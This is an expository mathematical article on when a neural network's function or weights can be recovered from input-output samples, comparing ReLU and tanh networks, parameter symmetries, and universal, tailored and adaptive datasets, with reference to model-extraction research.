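# Recovering a neural network from its inputs and outputs: how the choice of data sets the limits

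## Networks, samples and three ways to choose the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It passes a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of simple units called neurons and returns one or more numbers. Training sets the adjustable numbers. Someone who uses the network through a website or a programming interface normally sees only the output for each input. Recovering the network means using these pairs of inputs and outputs to work out the function that produced them, or even the adjustable numbers inside it. Mathematicians treat this as a problem of identifiability. In computer security it is called model extraction, and it matters because a company may have spent a great deal on the adjustable numbers and want to keep them secret.

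A polynomial of degree n in one variable has n + 1 coefficients, and its values at any n + 1 different points determine all of them. The same points therefore work for every polynomial of that degree. In *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, Xia and Xu (2025) start from this comparison and ask whether a finite set of samples can also determine a network. The answer is not obvious. Each sample of a polynomial gives a linear equation in its coefficients, but most of a network's parameters are inside a nonlinear function, so counting equations and unknowns is not enough to show that the samples determine the network.

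### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network worth studying has a single layer of neurons between input and output:

f(x) = Σ s_k σ(a_k·x + b_k) + c, summed over k = 1, …, m.

The network's input x is a list of d numbers, and m is the number of neurons. Neuron k multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products, which gives a_k·x, where a_k is the list of its d weights. It then adds a number b_k, its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results, with weights s_k, plus a constant c.

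Each neuron has d + 2 adjustable numbers: d in a_k, one in b_k and one in s_k. Adding the constant gives a total of P = m(d + 2) + 1. For d = 5 inputs and m = 10 neurons, P = 10 · 7 + 1 = 71. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, use a count that also covers deeper networks, in which the outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. Each layer adds its own width times one more than the width of the layer before it. In the example, the hidden layer adds 10 · (5 + 1) = 60 and the output layer adds 1 · (10 + 1) = 11, which gives the same total of 71.

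These 71 numbers are the network's parameters. Its architecture is everything that stays the same when the parameters change: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) makes the same distinction, except that it fixes the activation separately.

Two activations matter most here. The first is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(t, 0), which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With one input, the function s·ReLU(ax + b) is flat on one side of the point x = −b/a and a sloping straight line on the other. The neuron switches on or off at this point, called the kink. A sum of ten such neurons is a broken line with at most ten kinks. With d inputs, the kink is the set where a·x + b = 0, which is a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and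 a hyperplane in general.

The second activation is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(t) = (e^t − e^−t)/(e^t + e^−t), which increases smoothly from −1 to 1. It is also analytic, a stronger property than smoothness, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. The logistic sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), is the same curve stretched and shifted, since tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1. Any tanh network can therefore be rewritten as a sigmoid network with the same number of neurons, so it makes little difference which of the two a theorem is stated for.

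### What counts as recovery

Function recovery means finding a network that gives the same output as the target on every input. Parameter recovery means finding the target's weights and biases, which Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, rightly call the stricter goal. Recovering their exact values is impossible, however, as the example of a single neuron shows.

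A single ReLU neuron with a = 2, b = −1, s = 3 and c = 0 computes f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1). Doubling a and b and halving s gives 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2), which is the same function because ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t) for every t. At x = 2, for example, the two formulas give 3 · 3 = 9 and 1.5 · 6 = 9, and at x = 0 both give 0. Inputs and outputs therefore cannot distinguish a = 2 from a = 4, and the same argument works for any positive factor. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) accordingly call the goal of copying the weights exactly "purely a strawman" in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

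A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the neurons is one symmetry and rescaling them is another, though tanh networks have a sign change instead of the scaling. Parameter recovery therefore always means recovery up to symmetries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) accepts the same limit for a much larger object, the building block of language models. It seeks a functionally equivalent block and does not try to recover raw weights that no output could reveal.

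Some networks have a worse redundancy than this. If s_k = 0, neuron k contributes nothing and its a_k and b_k could be anything at all. If two neurons share the same a and b, only the sum of their output weights matters. Less visibly, Xia and Xu consider four ReLU neurons arranged as

ReLU(a_1·x) − ReLU(−a_1·x) + ReLU(a_2·x) − ReLU(−a_2·x).

Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the whole expression equals (a_1 + a_2)·x, which two neurons can compute as ReLU((a_1 + a_2)·x) − ReLU(−(a_1 + a_2)·x). The four-neuron network has more neurons than it needs, and its function depends on a_1 and a_2 only through their sum. A network is irreducible if no network of the same kind with fewer neurons computes the same function. Two irreducible networks with different numbers of neurons therefore can't compute the same function, because the larger one would be reducible. This is why Xia and Xu compare irreducible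 networks only with others that have the same m.

Recovery may also be exact or approximate, a distinction older than the work on networks. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) defines exact identification as requiring the learner to stop and make one guess, which must be right. She contrasts this with Leslie Valiant's criterion, which requires only that, with high probability, the guess be wrong on at most a small share of inputs, weighted by how often they occur. For networks, Carlini and colleagues use two tolerances, ε and p. They count two functions f and g as equivalent on a region if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all but a fraction p of the inputs in it. Setting both tolerances to zero gives exact function recovery on that region. If p is positive, however small, the two functions may differ by any amount on a small enough part of the region.

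One can also ask for approximate parameters, but networks that compute similar functions do not necessarily have similar weights. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) order the possible requirements from weaker to stronger. Identifiability means that equal outputs on the data imply equal parameters, up to symmetries. Inverse stability also requires that nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal parameters. Stable recovery further requires an algorithm that finds the parameters approximately from noisy outputs, with a guarantee on the error. Data may determine a network completely even when nobody knows a practical way to compute the network from them.

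Much of the security literature studies weaker goals than these. An attacker may only want a copy that gives ordinary images the same labels as the original does, including the original's mistakes, or one that simply does the task well. Jagielski and colleagues call the first goal fidelity and the second task accuracy. A copy can score highly on both and still differ from the original on most of the input space, which contains no ordinary images.

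### One list, many lists, or questions in turn

Grohs and Trödler treat the choice of the observation set as a central issue, asking whether it can be finite and how its size must grow with the architecture. A simpler learning problem shows how much the number of examples needed can depend on how the inputs are chosen. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has the value 0 below some threshold and 1 from there on, and we want to locate the threshold to within 0.001. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) compare three ways to choose the inputs in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. Drawing them at random takes about 1,000 examples. A learner who picks them one at a time can halve the remaining interval at every step and needs about 10. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two, one just below it and one just above. A fixed list that must work for every possible threshold does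 no better than random drawing, since it needs a point in every stretch of length 0.001.

The corresponding possibilities for networks differ in the order in which "there is" and "for every" appear. Here f and g are functions that networks of one fixed architecture compute.

- *Universal dataset.* There is a finite list of inputs such that, for every f and every g, if f and g agree on the list, they agree everywhere.
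- *Tailored dataset.* For every f there is a finite list of inputs such that, for every g, if g agrees with f on the list, it agrees with f everywhere.
- *Adaptive queries.* There is a rule for choosing each next input from the outputs seen so far such that, for every f, the rule stops after finitely many inputs and the outputs then leave f as the only candidate.

The first case requires one list that works for every network, while the second lets the list depend on the network. Xia and Xu pose these as two questions, with f and g restricted to irreducible networks. The adaptive case resembles the first because one rule must work for all networks, and the second because each network may end up with its own list.

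A universal dataset gives a rule for adaptive queries, which is to query every input on the list and ignore the outputs until the end. A successful rule in turn gives a tailored dataset for each network f, made up of the inputs the rule chooses when run on f. If a network g agrees with f on all of these inputs, the rule chooses the same inputs for g and gives the same final answer, so g must be f. The converses do not follow from the definitions. Having a tailored dataset for every network does not imply that a single dataset works for all of them, and it does not give someone who has never seen the network a way to choose the right dataset.

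The three definitions suit different situations. A universal dataset suits a standard test, whose designer chooses the inputs before knowing which network will be tested. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies one such practice, in which researchers give the same inputs, called probes, to many networks and train a second model to predict a property of each network, such as its accuracy on test data, from its outputs. The idea appeared earlier in learning theory, for families of yes-or-no functions. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) contrasts a "universal identification sequence", which tells apart all the members of a family, with a teaching sequence, which may vary with the target function.

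Someone who already knows the network, such as its owner or a teacher, can choose a tailored dataset to convey it to somebody else. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot put that knowledge directly into a student's head, and so chooses samples that make the difference plain. Similarly, the owner of a network could hand over a list of inputs with their outputs, and a recipient who knew the architecture could in principle work out the function, because only one would fit. An outsider could not draw up this list without already knowing the network.

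Adaptive queries suit that outsider, who has access to the network's outputs but not to its weights. In Angluin's version, the membership query, the learner names an item and is told whether it belongs to an unknown set. In her illustration, the set contains the pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner asks about one pair at a time. A network's reply is usually a number, which carries far more information than a yes or no. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where an attacker has texts of their own choosing encrypted and tries to work out the key, which corresponds to the network's weights. Cryptographers design ciphers to withstand such attacks, but nobody designs networks that way, which gives the network's attacker an advantage.

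An attacker may also already have a list of inputs and have found weights that reproduce the network's outputs on all of them. As Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe, the attacker must then decide whether this match proves the weights correct or whether more queries are needed. The network's provider would like assurance that the match does not prove the weights correct.

Ordinary training data fit none of these descriptions, because nobody chose them to tell networks apart. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) separates learning from randomly sampled examples from learning by choosing every input, because results about random examples concern prediction, not exact recovery of the model. A related distinction exists in compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian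 Matrices* (2010) explains that a "uniform" guarantee covers all such signals with one set of measurements, while a "nonuniform" guarantee holds for a given signal and does not imply that any single set works for all of them.

### What the learner knows at the start

The definitions give the learner a lot of information, starting with the architecture. Without a limit on the number of neurons, no finite dataset could be enough to identify the target. This follows from a theorem of Allan Pinkus, which Xia and Xu cite: with any continuous activation that is not a polynomial, n neurons can produce any prescribed values at any n different points. So given n samples of the target, a network with n + 1 neurons can match them all and take any value at one further point. If the learner knows that the target has exactly ten neurons, it can rule out any such network unless ten neurons can compute the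 same function.

The learner also receives exact outputs, real numbers with all their digits. A computer cannot provide that precision, and the attack by Carlini and colleagues assumes 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits. They also assume that the learner sees the network's full numerical output, but many services return only the most likely label.

Finally, the learner may choose any input, including lists of numbers that correspond to no image or sentence, and points as close together as the task requires. An interface that accepts only whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255 removes much of this freedom. Later sections drop these assumptions. The definitions of universal and tailored datasets also ignore computing time. They require that only one function fit the data, however long it takes to find.

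## What the complete function reveals about the weights

No dataset can reveal more about a network's weights than the network's exact outputs on every input, because every dataset is a selection from these. If two networks compute the same function, no inputs can distinguish them, even if the learner chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Here a network is identifiable if every network with the same architecture and function has the same weights, up to reordering of neurons and either sign changes (for tanh) or positive scaling (for ReLU). Almost every tanh network is identifiable. Some ReLU networks are identifiable and some are not, and small changes to the weights need not turn one kind into the other.

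### Tanh networks

Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights a, bias b and output weight s leaves its contribution unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 10! orderings and 2^10 choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion separate weight settings give the same function.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer and the same function differ only by reordering and sign changes. For networks with one input, complex numbers give a short explanation. Because tanh is analytic, the network's values at real inputs also determine its values at complex inputs. The function tanh(t) has poles, points near which it grows without bound, at t = ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. The neuron s·tanh(ax + b) therefore has a vertical column of poles in the complex plane, at real part −b/a and spaced π/|a| apart. For a = 2 and b = −1, the column is at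 real part 1/2 and the spacing is π/2. The column's position and spacing determine a and b up to a common sign. The strength of the poles, s/a, then gives s.

When several neurons have their columns of poles at the same place, the pole nearest the real axis belongs only to the neuron with the largest |a|. The learner can therefore work out that neuron, subtract it from the function and repeat. When no poles remain, only the constant c is left.

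Fefferman and Markel extended uniqueness to any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993). Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to a second-layer neuron grows without bound and passes through infinitely many points where tanh has a pole. The second layer's poles therefore accumulate around each pole of the first layer, and the third layer's around each pole of the second. The learner can find the points where poles accumulate, then the points where those points accumulate, and so on until none are left. The number of rounds gives the number of layers, and the last points found are the first layer's poles, which give its weights. The spacing of the poles around them gives the next layer's weights. So the complete function determines even the architecture, which a learner with finitely many samples has to know beforehand.

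The proof needs some conditions. Every weight must be non-zero, and the biases within a layer must be non-zero and differ in absolute value. In addition, the ratio of two weights leading out of the same neuron must not be a fraction with a small denominator. A single zero weight is enough to put a network outside the theorem, and Fefferman and Markel themselves hoped for minimal hypotheses. Verner Vlačić and Helmut Bölcskei relaxed the conditions considerably in 2021. Grohs and Trödler state the relaxed version as three requirements and call a network that meets them regular:

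- *Every hidden neuron has a non-zero incoming weight.* Otherwise it always outputs tanh(b), and one can raise its output weight by 1 and lower the next layer's bias by tanh(b) without any effect on the function.
- *Every hidden neuron has a non-zero outgoing weight.* This excludes neurons that contribute nothing.
- *No two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.* Opposite neurons are as redundant as equal ones: s_1·tanh(2x − 1) + s_2·tanh(−2x + 1) equals (s_1 − s_2)·tanh(2x − 1), so only the difference s_1 − s_2 matters.

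If two regular networks with the same architecture compute the same function, they differ only by reordering and sign changes. With one hidden layer, "regular" means the same as "irreducible". The irregular weight settings have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights give a regular network with probability one. A property that holds for all settings outside a set of measure zero is called generic.

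### Counting the visible directions

A second way to measure what the function reveals is to count the independent small changes to the weights that affect it. If each parameter θ_j changes by a tiny amount v_j, the output at x changes by about Σ v_j ∂f(x)/∂θ_j. The direction v is invisible if this sum is zero at every x, and visible otherwise. An architecture's functional dimension is the largest number of independent visible directions at any setting of its weights.

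Each ReLU neuron has at least one invisible direction, which comes from scaling. Where the neuron s·ReLU(a·x + b) is on, the derivative of its contribution is s·x_i with respect to the weight a_i, s with respect to b, and a·x + b with respect to s. Now move each a_i in proportion to a_i itself, b in proportion to b, and s in proportion to −s. The total change is

s(a·x) + s·b − s(a·x + b) = 0.

Where the neuron is off, all these derivatives are zero anyway. A ReLU network with P parameters and H hidden neurons therefore has at most P − H visible directions. The earlier example, with 71 parameters and 10 hidden neurons, has at most 61.

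A tanh network of the same size has all 71 dimensions. Grohs and Trödler proved that every direction is visible at each regular parameter setting, whatever the depth, and that every irregular setting has at least one invisible direction. Sign changes don't reduce the dimension because no small movement of the weights produces one. Grohs and Trödler's work on finite datasets also builds on their result.

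### What else a ReLU network can hide

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when their weights differ by more than scaling and reordering. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give small examples of four ways this can happen.

The first concerns the side on which a neuron is on. A kink shows where a neuron switches, but since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), reversing the neuron keeps the kink and the change of slope and alters the function only by a linear term. If the linear terms of several reversed neurons cancel, nobody can detect the reversal. An example is

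ReLU(2x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(−x_1 − x_2).

The three expressions inside the brackets add up to zero, so changing all their signs doesn't change the function. For example, at the point (3, 1) the original gives 2 + 2 + 0 and the version with reversed signs gives 0 + 0 + 4, and both sums are 4. In a network with one hidden layer, this cancellation happens only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which they don't in a generic network.

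In deeper ReLU networks, the complete function can leave a bias undetermined without any coincidence among the weights. Every layer after the first receives only non-negative numbers, so a second-layer neuron with positive weights and a positive bias never switches off. It acts as a linear function and has no kink to fix its bias. Raising that bias by t and lowering the next layer's bias by s·t, where s is the weight connecting the two neurons, leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom survives small changes to the weights because they remain positive. A limited range of inputs creates the same freedom for any neuron that stays on throughout that range. For example, if the learner only sees inputs above 1, ReLU(x + a) − a equals x for every positive a, so the data cannot determine a.

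A later layer can also hide a kink produced by an earlier one. For example, a network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers can compute ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a) for some positive a. The first neuron switches on at x = −a, but the second stays off until x reaches 1, so the whole network computes ReLU(x − 1) for every a. At x = 3, a = 1 gives 4 − 2 = 2, and a = 5 gives 8 − 6 = 2.

Even when every kink in the function is known, it may be impossible to tell which layer produced each one. The formulas −ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1 describe the same function, with kinks at 0 and 1, but the first layer produces the kink at 0 in the first formula and the kink at 1 in the second. When the input is a single number, every kink is a single point, so its shape does not show which layer produced it.

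With two or more inputs, the shape of a kink helps tell the layers apart. A first-layer neuron has a straight kink, while a later neuron's kink can bend where it crosses an earlier one. For example, the kink of the second-layer neuron ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2) − 1) follows the vertical line x_1 = 1 where x_2 is negative and the slanted line x_1 = x_2 + 1 where x_2 is positive. It bends at x_2 = 0, where the first-layer neuron ReLU(x_2) switches.

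### When ReLU weights are unique

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues turn these failures into four conditions. They allow the learner to know the function only on a region Ω of the input space, but this region must have an interior, so a finite list of inputs does not qualify. For every hidden layer they require the following:

- *The neurons' lists of incoming weights are linearly independent.* This excludes the example with three neurons on two inputs. It also means that no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it.
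- *Every neuron switches somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reaches it from Ω.* This excludes neurons that are always on or always off.
- *Wherever a neuron switches, the remaining layers pass the change on to the output.* This excludes concealed kinks.
- *The kinks that come from later layers do not fill an entire hyperplane within the region that the learner can see.* A complete straight kink must then belong to the first layer.

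The proof removes one layer at a time. The complete hyperplanes give the first layer's weights, and the same argument then applies to the rest of the network. If two networks of the same architecture agree on Ω and both satisfy the conditions, they are equal up to reordering and positive scaling. A learner who has found matching weights can check that those weights satisfy the conditions, but the theorem does not rule out an unknown target that computes the same function and violates the conditions.

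David Rolnick and Konrad Kording gave a different set of conditions in 2020. These conditions do not restrict the widths, but they require the kink of every neuron to cross the kinks of all neurons in the neighbouring layers. This is a strong requirement, and the theorem again compares only networks that satisfy it. Also in 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that, in architectures whose layers do not widen, some weight settings are unique among all generic networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) distinguish these weaker kinds of uniqueness from full uniqueness, in which no other weights at all give the same function.

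They then prove the full kind for nearly every architecture. If the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, the architecture has a non-empty open set of identifiable parameter settings. Open means that any small enough change to a setting in the set gives another setting in the set. The theorem covers both widening and narrowing layers.

The proof builds such a network layer by layer. Inside a chosen region, the kinks of one layer do not meet, and each kink of the next layer crosses all of them. At each point of the region, at least one neuron in every later layer is on, so no kink disappears from the output. The bends at the crossings then show which neuron comes earlier. This establishes uniqueness among generic networks. The exceptional weight settings produce a lower-dimensional set of functions, so Grillo and Montúfar extend the result to all networks by restricting the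 open set to networks whose functions lie outside that set.

It follows that the upper bound on visible directions is exact, so the functional dimension of all these architectures is P minus the number of hidden neurons. The example with 5 inputs and 10 neurons therefore has 61 visible directions at suitable weights. Layers of width one remain an open case. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so later kinks cannot cross one another in the way the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable parameters, but they call this "somewhat speculative".

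In the same paper, Grillo and Montúfar also show that a ReLU network can fail to be identifiable even when it has no surplus neurons, unlike a tanh network with one hidden layer. Their theorem covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer, including input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each of these architectures has an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed.

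The construction uses two neurons in the last hidden layer that are always on. Suppose they compute u and v, and the output layer adds them up as p·u + q·v. For any small number t,

p·u + q·v = (p − t·q)·u + q·(v + t·u).

The network therefore gives the same output if a neuron computes v + t·u instead of v and the output weights are adjusted to compensate. If t is small enough, the new neuron is still always on. Both neurons are needed when the network has two or more outputs, because the vectors p and q point in different directions and one linear neuron can contribute only one direction.

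### All the symmetries of two hidden layers

For one family of networks, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) completely describes how the weights can vary without changing the function. These networks have two hidden layers and an output layer, and the first hidden layer has at least two neurons but no more than there are inputs. In this "bottleneck" case, the first layer's outputs generically cover all lists of non-negative numbers, so one can determine exactly what the second layer does with them.

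Whether a generic network of this kind is identifiable depends only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. It is unidentifiable if at least one of these statements holds, and identifiable otherwise:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
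- There is one first-layer neuron to which every second-layer neuron gives a positive weight, while all the other weights and all the biases in the second layer are negative.

In the third case, the second layer hides a kink. The second-layer neurons stay off until the favoured first-layer neuron is well past its switching point, so that neuron's kink can shift without changing the function if the second layer's biases are adjusted to compensate. If the second layer has at least two neurons, the function leaves only the hidden kink's position undetermined. Each second-layer neuron produces a visible piece of kink parallel to the hidden one, which reveals the hidden kink's direction. If the second layer has just one neuron, the other first-layer neurons can also be active on the opposite side of their kinks, with a matching change to the favoured neuron.

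Neurons that are always on can leave much more freedom. If r second-layer neurons are always on, and r is smaller than both the width of the first layer and the number of outputs, the weights and biases that give the same function form an r²-dimensional family, not counting scaling. One such neuron leaves one free dimension, because a change in its bias can be offset by a change in the output bias, and three such neurons leave nine.

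Gegenfurtner and colleagues also bound the share of identifiable networks when all weights and biases come uniformly from a ball around zero. Every combination of signs is then equally likely, so one can count exactly what share passes the sign test. With two neurons in each hidden layer, 34 of the 64 combinations pass, or 53 percent. With ten in each, 99 percent pass, because ten weights and a bias rarely all have the same sign. Training does not pick weights uniformly from a ball, so these figures do not apply to trained networks, but the test is easy to apply to a network with known weights. An algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether two generic networks of this kind compute the same function.

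A natural plan for deeper networks would be to check the layers two at a time. For networks with polynomial activations that works, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct ReLU networks with three hidden layers in which the first and second layers are identifiable as a pair, the second and third are too, and all three together are not. The reason is that earlier layers restrict the values that later ones receive. For example, let y_1 = ReLU(x_1) and y_2 = ReLU(x_2), and let the second layer compute

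z_1 = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + 1) and z_2 = ReLU(−y_1 + 2y_2 + 1).

A third-layer neuron computes ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1). If we study the second and third layers alone, we can choose any input y. At y = (−3, −2), both z_1 and z_2 are zero, so the third-layer neuron is off. In the full network, y_1 and y_2 are never negative, so z_1 + z_2 is always at least 2. The neuron is therefore always on, and the complete function does not determine its bias.

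### Some weights, almost all weights, every weight

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different sets of weights. For tanh, uniqueness holds at every regular setting, and almost every setting is regular. For ReLU, Grillo and Montúfar prove that identifiable settings fill some open set, and that in many architectures unidentifiable ones fill another. "Most ReLU networks" in their title refers to architectures, and the size of the identifiable set in general remains an open problem. A learner who knows that a ReLU architecture has identifiable parameters therefore cannot conclude that a particular network is identifiable. The functional dimension does not settle this either, since it is the highest count that any weights of the architecture reach.

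Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) argue in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* that a lack of identifiability sets neural networks apart from other smooth statistical models. This seems to go against the results for tanh. They support their claim with two theorems about the best possible fit to data.

The first theorem shows that if the average of a quantity Y depends on an input X, then under mild conditions the best-fitting network of any fixed architecture predicts Y with lower mean squared error than the best constant guess. The second theorem concerns smooth models that can produce a constant function and are identifiable there in two senses: every small change to the parameters that produce the constant changes the function, and any parameters that give nearly the same function are close to those parameters. For each such model, there is a non-constant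 relationship between X and Y for which the best fit is a constant.

Their example compares the logistic curve σ(α + βx) with the one-neuron network γ + δ·σ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic sigmoid. Suppose X is normally distributed around zero and the average of Y is 1/2 plus a small term that is the same at x and −x. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so improving the fit on one side of zero worsens it on the other, and the best choice is the constant 1/2. The network fits better because it can also adjust the curve's height and starting level. The logistic curve equals 1/2 everywhere only if α = β = 0, whereas the network does so for any α and β when δ = 0 and γ = 1/2.

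This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems for tanh, because Chatterjee and Sudijono test identifiability at a constant function. In a network that computes a constant, every hidden neuron is redundant, so the weights are always irregular. They also count reordering neurons as a failure of identifiability, so by their definition no network with two or more different neurons in a layer is identifiable.

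Their theorems show that a smooth model meeting their technical conditions can learn something from every relationship only if it lacks identifiability, in one of their two senses, at constant functions. They do not show that this is enough. For example, replacing β in the logistic curve with a sum β_1 + β_2 makes the parameters unidentifiable everywhere, but the model still produces the same curves and fails on the same data.

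## One fixed dataset for every network

The complete function gives the learner infinitely many values, whereas a universal dataset must distinguish networks using finitely many. Whether such a dataset exists depends on the activation. ReLU architectures have none, but for a tanh architecture with P parameters, almost every list of 2P + 1 inputs is a universal dataset.

### A bump between two samples

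Three ReLU neurons with one input can produce a function that is zero everywhere except on a short interval:

h(x) = ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε).

To the left of c − ε all three neurons are off, so h is zero. The first neuron switches on at c − ε, and h rises with slope 1 until it reaches the height ε at x = c. There the second neuron switches on and changes the slope to −1, which brings h back to zero at c + ε. The third neuron then switches on and makes the slope zero. Further to the right all three neurons are on, and

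(x − c + ε) − 2(x − c) + (x − c − ε) = 0.

The graph is a triangular bump, which mathematicians call a hat function.

Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite dataset can identify all ReLU networks with three hidden neurons. For any finite dataset, they choose a point c between two neighbouring samples and two different values of ε, both smaller than the distance from c to the nearest sample. The two resulting hats are zero at every sample but have different heights at c.

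For example, let the samples be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With c = 0.25, the hats with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 are both zero at all eleven samples, but at x = 0.25 their values are 0.01 and 0.02. Adding more samples narrows the gaps, but narrower hats still fit inside them. Networks that agree on the samples can also differ by any amount elsewhere. If we multiply all the output weights by a million, both hats are still zero at the samples, but their peaks rise to 10,000 and 20,000.

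Larger architectures have the same problem. With d inputs, we can pick a direction a and use a·x in place of x. A finite dataset produces only finitely many values of a·x, so we can again place the hat in a gap between them. The hat is then zero outside a thin slab between two parallel hyperplanes. If the layer has more than three neurons, we give both networks the same additional ones. If there are more layers, a neuron in the next layer can pass the hat on unchanged, because the hat is never negative and ReLU(t) = t for t ≥ 0.

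A single neuron is enough if inputs can be arbitrarily large. ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(x − 3) are both zero on any dataset whose samples lie below 2, and for any other dataset we can move both kinks past the largest sample. The hat example is stronger because its two networks differ in the middle of the sampled range.

### Irreducible networks

When we use hats in a large architecture, some neurons may be superfluous. Xia and Xu prove that no universal dataset exists even for irreducible networks, which need all their neurons. For any finite dataset in d ≥ 2 dimensions and any m ≥ 2, there are two irreducible ReLU networks with m neurons that agree on the dataset but compute different functions.

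Their construction starts from a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 that misses every sample, which always exists because there are only finitely many samples. Let n be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to w. Tilting the hyperplane slightly in opposite directions gives two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b + ε n·x) + ReLU(w·x + b − ε n·x).

If ε is small enough, the two neurons are either both on or both off at each sample. When both are on, the tilts cancel and f(x) = 2(w·x + b), and when both are off, f(x) = 0. Neither value depends on ε, so two networks with different small values of ε agree on the whole dataset. They differ only in and around the thin wedge between the tilted hyperplanes, where one neuron is on and the other is off. If m > 2, both networks have the same additional neurons.

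For example, the two-input network ReLU(x_1 + εx_2) + ReLU(x_1 − εx_2) has the same outputs for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 on the samples (1, 3), (−2, 5) and (0.5, −4). For ε = 0.1 the outputs are 1.3 + 0.7 = 2, 0, and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. For ε = 0.05 they are 1.15 + 0.85 = 2, 0, and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. At the unsampled point (0, 10), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.5.

Both networks are irreducible because each kink lies on a different hyperplane and needs its own neuron. Irreducibility guarantees that every neuron affects the function somewhere, but the dataset may have no sample there. In the two-neuron example, the complete function determines the weights up to reordering and scaling. So whatever dataset is chosen beforehand, a network can be identifiable from its complete function and still agree on every sample with a network that computes a different function.

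Excluding a set of networks of measure zero does not help. Suppose a network with one input has two neurons that are on to the right of their kinks, and both kinks, k_1 and k_2, lie in the same gap between samples. Let Δ_1 and Δ_2 be the changes of slope at the kinks. To the left of the gap the two neurons contribute nothing, and to the right they contribute

(Δ_1 + Δ_2)x − (Δ_1k_1 + Δ_2k_2).

The samples can determine only the two combinations in brackets, which leaves two of the four numbers free. Both kinks stay in the gap when the weights change slightly, so the networks with this problem form an open set. Xia and Xu's wedge is an example of this. Along a line parallel to w, changing ε moves two kinks in the same gap symmetrically towards or away from each other.

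### Why tanh networks are different

The argument for ReLU relies on two functions that agree on whole intervals and differ elsewhere, which is impossible for analytic functions such as tanh networks. If the difference between two analytic functions is zero on an interval, all its Taylor coefficients there are zero, so the difference is zero everywhere. Two tanh networks therefore cannot differ only in the gap between two samples.

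Two networks could still agree at the samples and differ in between. Analyticity alone does not rule this out, since sin(πx) is analytic and equals the zero function at every whole number. Ruling it out depends on the architecture, which limits how often two of its functions can meet.

Xia and Xu find such a limit for networks with one input and logistic sigmoid neurons, and their result also covers tanh. In a weighted sum of n sigmoids and a constant, each sigmoid is a fraction with the denominator 1 + e^−(ax + b). These denominators are always positive, so multiplying the sum by all n of them does not change where it is zero. Expanding the product gives a sum of at most 2^n exponentials of the form e^−αx, one for each subset of the neurons. A sum of N exponentials with different rates α is zero at no more than N − 1 points unless all its coefficients are zero.

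The difference between two one-input networks with m neurons each is a sum of at most 2m sigmoids and a constant, so if it is zero at 2^(2m) different points, it is zero everywhere. Any 2^(2m) different points therefore form a universal dataset for these networks. Four points are enough for one neuron, and about a million are enough for ten.

For a network with d > 1 inputs, Xia and Xu place their samples on lines through the origin. On the line in direction v, a neuron with weights a behaves like a neuron with the single weight a·v, so two neurons with different weights a and a′ can look the same on that line if a·v = a′·v. To limit this, Xia and Xu choose the directions so that any d of them span the whole space. The equation a·v = a′·v can then hold for at most d − 1 of the directions.

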